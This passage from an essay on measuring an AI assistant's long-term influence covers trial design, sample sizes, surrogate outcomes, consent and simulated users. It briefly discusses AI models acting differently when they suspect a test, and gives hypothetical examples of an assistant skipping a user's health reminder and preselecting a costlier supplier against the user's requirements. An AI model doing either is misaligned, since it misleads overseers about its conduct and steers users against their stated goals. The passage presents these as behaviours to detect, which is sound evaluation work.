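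Researchers can estimate β separately for different periods of a long trial. Atluri and colleagues did this for days 1 to 30, 31 to 120 and 121 to 182 of their 182-day trial of text messages to heart patients.

### Why individual randomization isn't enough

The estimate also depends on how often the other prompts arrive. Qian and colleagues point out that a prompt that works well when people get one every other day may do nothing when they get four a day. A trial that makes an offer in half of all weeks therefore can't show what an offer every week would do.

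Short-term estimates can also make an annoying assistant look better than it is. If prompts lead some users to mute it, those users become unavailable and drop out of the calculation. The method in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* partly corrects for this by measuring each prompt's effect at the end of the trial, which includes any loss from making people unavailable later.

But this method changes only one prompt at a time and leaves the rest of the schedule in place. To learn what people would do without any prompts, researchers would need participants who received none by chance. At HeartSteps' rates, a participant had about a one in 140 billion chance of getting no suggestions in a typical week. A holdout group, which is given no prompts, shows directly what people do without them.

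The holdout also has to be large. In the Drink Less trial, Bell and colleagues randomly assigned some other users to a daily notification or none for the first 30 days. Half of the users without notifications had stopped using the app by day 7, compared with day 11 for those with a daily notification. That difference could be due to chance, because the two groups had only 98 and 121 people, far fewer than the planned 400 each. So although the trial established a strong effect within the hour, the effect over the month remained uncertain.

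### What to record

Researchers should count orders from every supplier in every week, including those that users place without the assistant. Otherwise, they could mistake orders that users moved from another supplier or week for new ones. Relying only on UCLA's own vaccination figures would have led to the same mistake. The assistant's records won't include purchases in shops, so the trial needs expense records or a short regular survey from a random sample of each group.

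At the end of the six months, the assistant could ask a random half of each group to choose from a list of suppliers, shown in random order with current prices and nothing preselected. If A-arm users pick A more often than holdout users, the offers changed what they know or prefer. If the two groups choose alike, any earlier difference probably came from convenience or inattention.

The other half shouldn't get this question, because asking people to choose interrupts whatever habit or default they have. Instead, the assistant would stop making them offers, and the researchers would track their orders for another three months. This shows how much of the influence persists without prompts.

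It also helps to record how much each user spent and whether they now approve of their past orders. A user who switched to A and saved money has been influenced but may be glad of it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) similarly argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that researchers running long-term studies of AI should specify which changes would be harmful and why, since advice often aims to change what people do.

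### About 25,000 people per group

Suppose 20% of holdout users choose A at the end, and the researchers want to detect an increase of 1 percentage point. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 25,600.

The trial would therefore need about 102,000 users in four groups. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number:

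| Increase from 20% | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 pp | 1,100 |
| 3 pp | 2,900 |
| 1 pp | 25,600 |
| 0.5 pp | 101,000 |

Comparing the A arm with the B arm needs fewer people. If favoring A raises A's share from 20% to 21% and favoring B lowers it to 19%, the two arms differ by 2 points, which takes about 6,300 people per arm to detect. But that comparison can't show how far A's share in either arm is from what it would have been without the offers.

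A micro-randomized trial can detect the immediate effect of a prompt with far fewer people than a comparison between groups needs, because each person provides many comparisons. The effects of single offers will therefore usually become clear long before any difference between the groups does. A company might be tempted to stop the trial then, before it has measured whether the influence builds up.

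### Early results as stand-ins for late ones

Waiting six months for every decision is slow, so companies often predict late results from early ones. A "surrogate index" is a formula that uses past data to make this prediction. According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), it relies on the assumptions that the early outcomes capture everything about the treatment that matters later, and that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the new experiment as in the past data.

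The first assumption is doubtful for an assistant that keeps sending prompts, because prompts sent in month four can affect people in ways that no data from month one could capture. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of how the second can fail. Suppose people who are active seven days after joining a service also tend to be active after 60 days. If the company starts sending a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 will rise, but activity on day 60 may not.

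*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that two weeks of data from Netflix would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data in about 95% of tests. But the early data identified only 65% of the features that the later data supported, and 21% of the features that the early data favored lacked that later support. These figures imply that the two-month data supported launching only about 20 of the 200 features, so a rule of never launching anything would already have matched the later decisions about 90% of the time.

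How well early data predict long-term effects also depends on the feature. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users per group, who saw either a special page or the usual one when they first opened an updated app. The special page reduced page views in the first week, but the effect disappeared by the end of the third. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), a change to search on the Chinese app WeChat kept most of its early effect. Neither experiment involved repeated attempts to steer people toward one option, so they provide little evidence about whether the effects of such attempts build up.

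Early results are useful for finding assistant features that clearly do harm and for deciding which features deserve a long trial. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for checking whether a stand-in works.

### Dropout, updates and consent

Some users will leave over six months. If the offers annoy people who dislike A, the A group may end up with mostly people who like A, and the offers will look more effective than they are. The analysis should include everyone originally assigned to each group, with purchase records from outside the assistant where possible. Statisticians can also correct for missing outcomes, as *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (2024) does for prompts. These corrections work only if the recorded data account for who went missing.

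Dropout also dilutes the effect. If 20% of users stop using the assistant right away and it no longer influences them, a 1-point effect among the rest becomes 0.8 points overall. The trial then needs about 40,000 people per group instead of 25,600.

The assistant will probably change during the trial. If the company updates it every month, the final difference between the groups reflects the combined influence of several versions, and the latest one may have a stronger or weaker influence than the average. Updating all the groups at the same time keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how much each version contributed.

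People should be able to refuse to take part, though this makes the sample less typical. About 40% of people invited to join the Drink Less trial didn't consent. Telling participants that the trial varies which supplier the assistant suggests should do little harm to the results, since disclosure barely changed the effect of defaults in earlier experiments. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that a single consent form isn't enough for a long study and that people should be able to revise their consent during it. Someone who signed up for help with office supplies may be discussing their health or debts with the assistant by month five.

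Consent is harder when one option is better than the other. If A charges more than B, the trial leaves some people worse off so that others can learn from it. Researchers could limit the price difference, repay users' losses, and stop the trial if the losses reach a set amount. But users who expect repayment may look less closely at prices, so the trial would overstate the assistant's influence.

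Using equally good suppliers avoids the problem but creates another, because people are easier to steer when they don't care much about the choice. The results would probably overstate how far the assistant could move people toward an option that is clearly worse for them.

### Comparing an assistant's conduct with a neutral rule

The trial measures how strongly users respond when someone makes the assistant favor A, but not whether the assistant favors A in ordinary use. To test that, researchers need a log of what the assistant reminded users about, what it left out and what it preselected. They can compare each entry with the user's stated goals and with a simple neutral rule, such as "remind the user the day before every deadline they entered" or "preselect the cheapest product that meets the user's requirements".

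| Item | What the user asked for | Neutral rule | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax form | File by Friday | Remind on Thursday | Reminded on Thursday |
| Flu shot | Book by Wednesday | Remind on Tuesday | Sent no reminder |
| Printer paper | Cheapest recycled paper | Preselect B | Preselected A |

A few entries like these prove little. The assistant may have skipped the flu shot reminder because the user had already had three notifications that day, and B may have been out of stock. Across thousands of entries, though, such reasons should affect different tasks and suppliers about equally. If the assistant skips health reminders far more often than shopping reminders, something in the system favors shopping.

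Suppose the neutral rule would preselect A for 30% of orders and the assistant preselects it for 42%. To check whether the supplier's name is responsible, researchers can rerun the same orders with the names of A and B swapped and everything else unchanged. If the assistant still favors A, the cause isn't price or quality. They can then combine the log with the trial. If preselecting A raises the chance of an order from A by 25 points, the extra preselections shift

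0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03,

or 3% of all orders, to A.

An assistant's behavior may also change as it learns about its user. Li and colleagues recommend testing whole interaction histories instead of single replies. They suggest varying the order in which users reveal things, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and how the assistant responds when users disagree with it. They also recommend testing the product as people use it, because its memory and instructions can make the same model behave differently.

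AI models often infer that they are probably in a test, and may then behave differently. An obviously artificial office with one order and two invented suppliers could reveal that it is a test. Logs of ordinary use are better evidence because they record what the assistant did for real users. Researchers can also compare its choices in tests with its choices on similar real orders. If it favors supplier A only on the real orders, the test results don't reliably show how it behaves in ordinary use.

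These logs record people's lives in detail. Li and colleagues warn that monitoring long-term patterns could become a form of surveillance, and recommend collecting as little data as possible and keeping it for a limited time. A log for this purpose needs the task category, the options and the assistant's choice, but rarely the full conversation.

### Field data and simulated users

Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways to study the long-term effects of AI: controlled trials, records of ordinary use, and simulated users. Controlled trials can establish causes, but they usually last only weeks, and participants who know researchers are watching may act differently. Records of ordinary use cover more people and longer periods, but companies own most of them, and researchers can't use them to separate an assistant's influence from everything else in a person's life.

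Even detailed records can mislead without randomization. Li and colleagues discuss a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. In a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people told the AI more about themselves as they came to feel closer to it, but the study can't show whether either change caused the other.

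Simulated users are AI models that play the part of people. They are cheap, and researchers can expose them to months of invented interactions without harming anyone. But they provide poor evidence about influence, because they tend to go along with whatever the assistant does. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

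*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) identifies a deeper problem, which is that a simulated user in the usual setup can't give up the goal the researchers assigned. The instructions therefore fix the user's willingness to act, which is what a test of influence has to measure. If researchers tell a simulated user to buy paper, they can't learn from it whether a reminder would make a real person buy any.

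Better checks on simulators haven't solved this. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user had broken its own instructions in nearly a quarter of the runs in which an agent succeeded. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user give one agent more favorable feedback than others. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four sets of simulator tests detected the bias. A simulator that happened to favor A could distort a test of influence in the same way.

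Simulated users are more useful for studying how the assistant behaves than for predicting how real people would respond, which the trial has to measure. Researchers can have them generate six months of orders, complaints and changes of mind, then check whether the assistant starts to favor A or leave out alternatives.

### When to change or withdraw a feature

A company should decide before the trial which results would lead it to act. Otherwise, it can always find a reason to keep a profitable default. The response should match the problem:

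| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The assistant favors A more than users' stated requirements justify, even after researchers swap the names | Correct the selection rule without waiting for the trial to end |
| A-arm users pay more than neutral-arm users but don't prefer A when they choose freely | Replace the default with a question or a rule the user sets |
| The gap u − h is still growing in the sixth month | Limit the offers and extend the follow-up, because the six-month figure understates the eventual influence |
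| Reminders raise an action in the week they arrive but not in total, and more users mute the assistant | Withdraw those reminders, unless acting sooner has value in itself |
| Reminders help users complete more of the tasks they set themselves, and few users mute them | Keep the feature |

Finding no significant effect doesn't show that a feature is harmless. If the A arm and the holdout have 1,000 people each and show no difference, the true effect could still be as large as 3.5 percentage points in either direction. With 25,600 people each, that margin shrinks to 0.7 points. If the company will accept at most 1 point of influence toward a more expensive supplier, only the larger trial can show that the feature stays within that limit.

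Withdrawing reminders can also hurt users who have stopped keeping track of their own deadlines. The company could warn users, remove the feature for a randomly chosen group, and compare how many deadlines that group misses with how many are missed by users who still have it.
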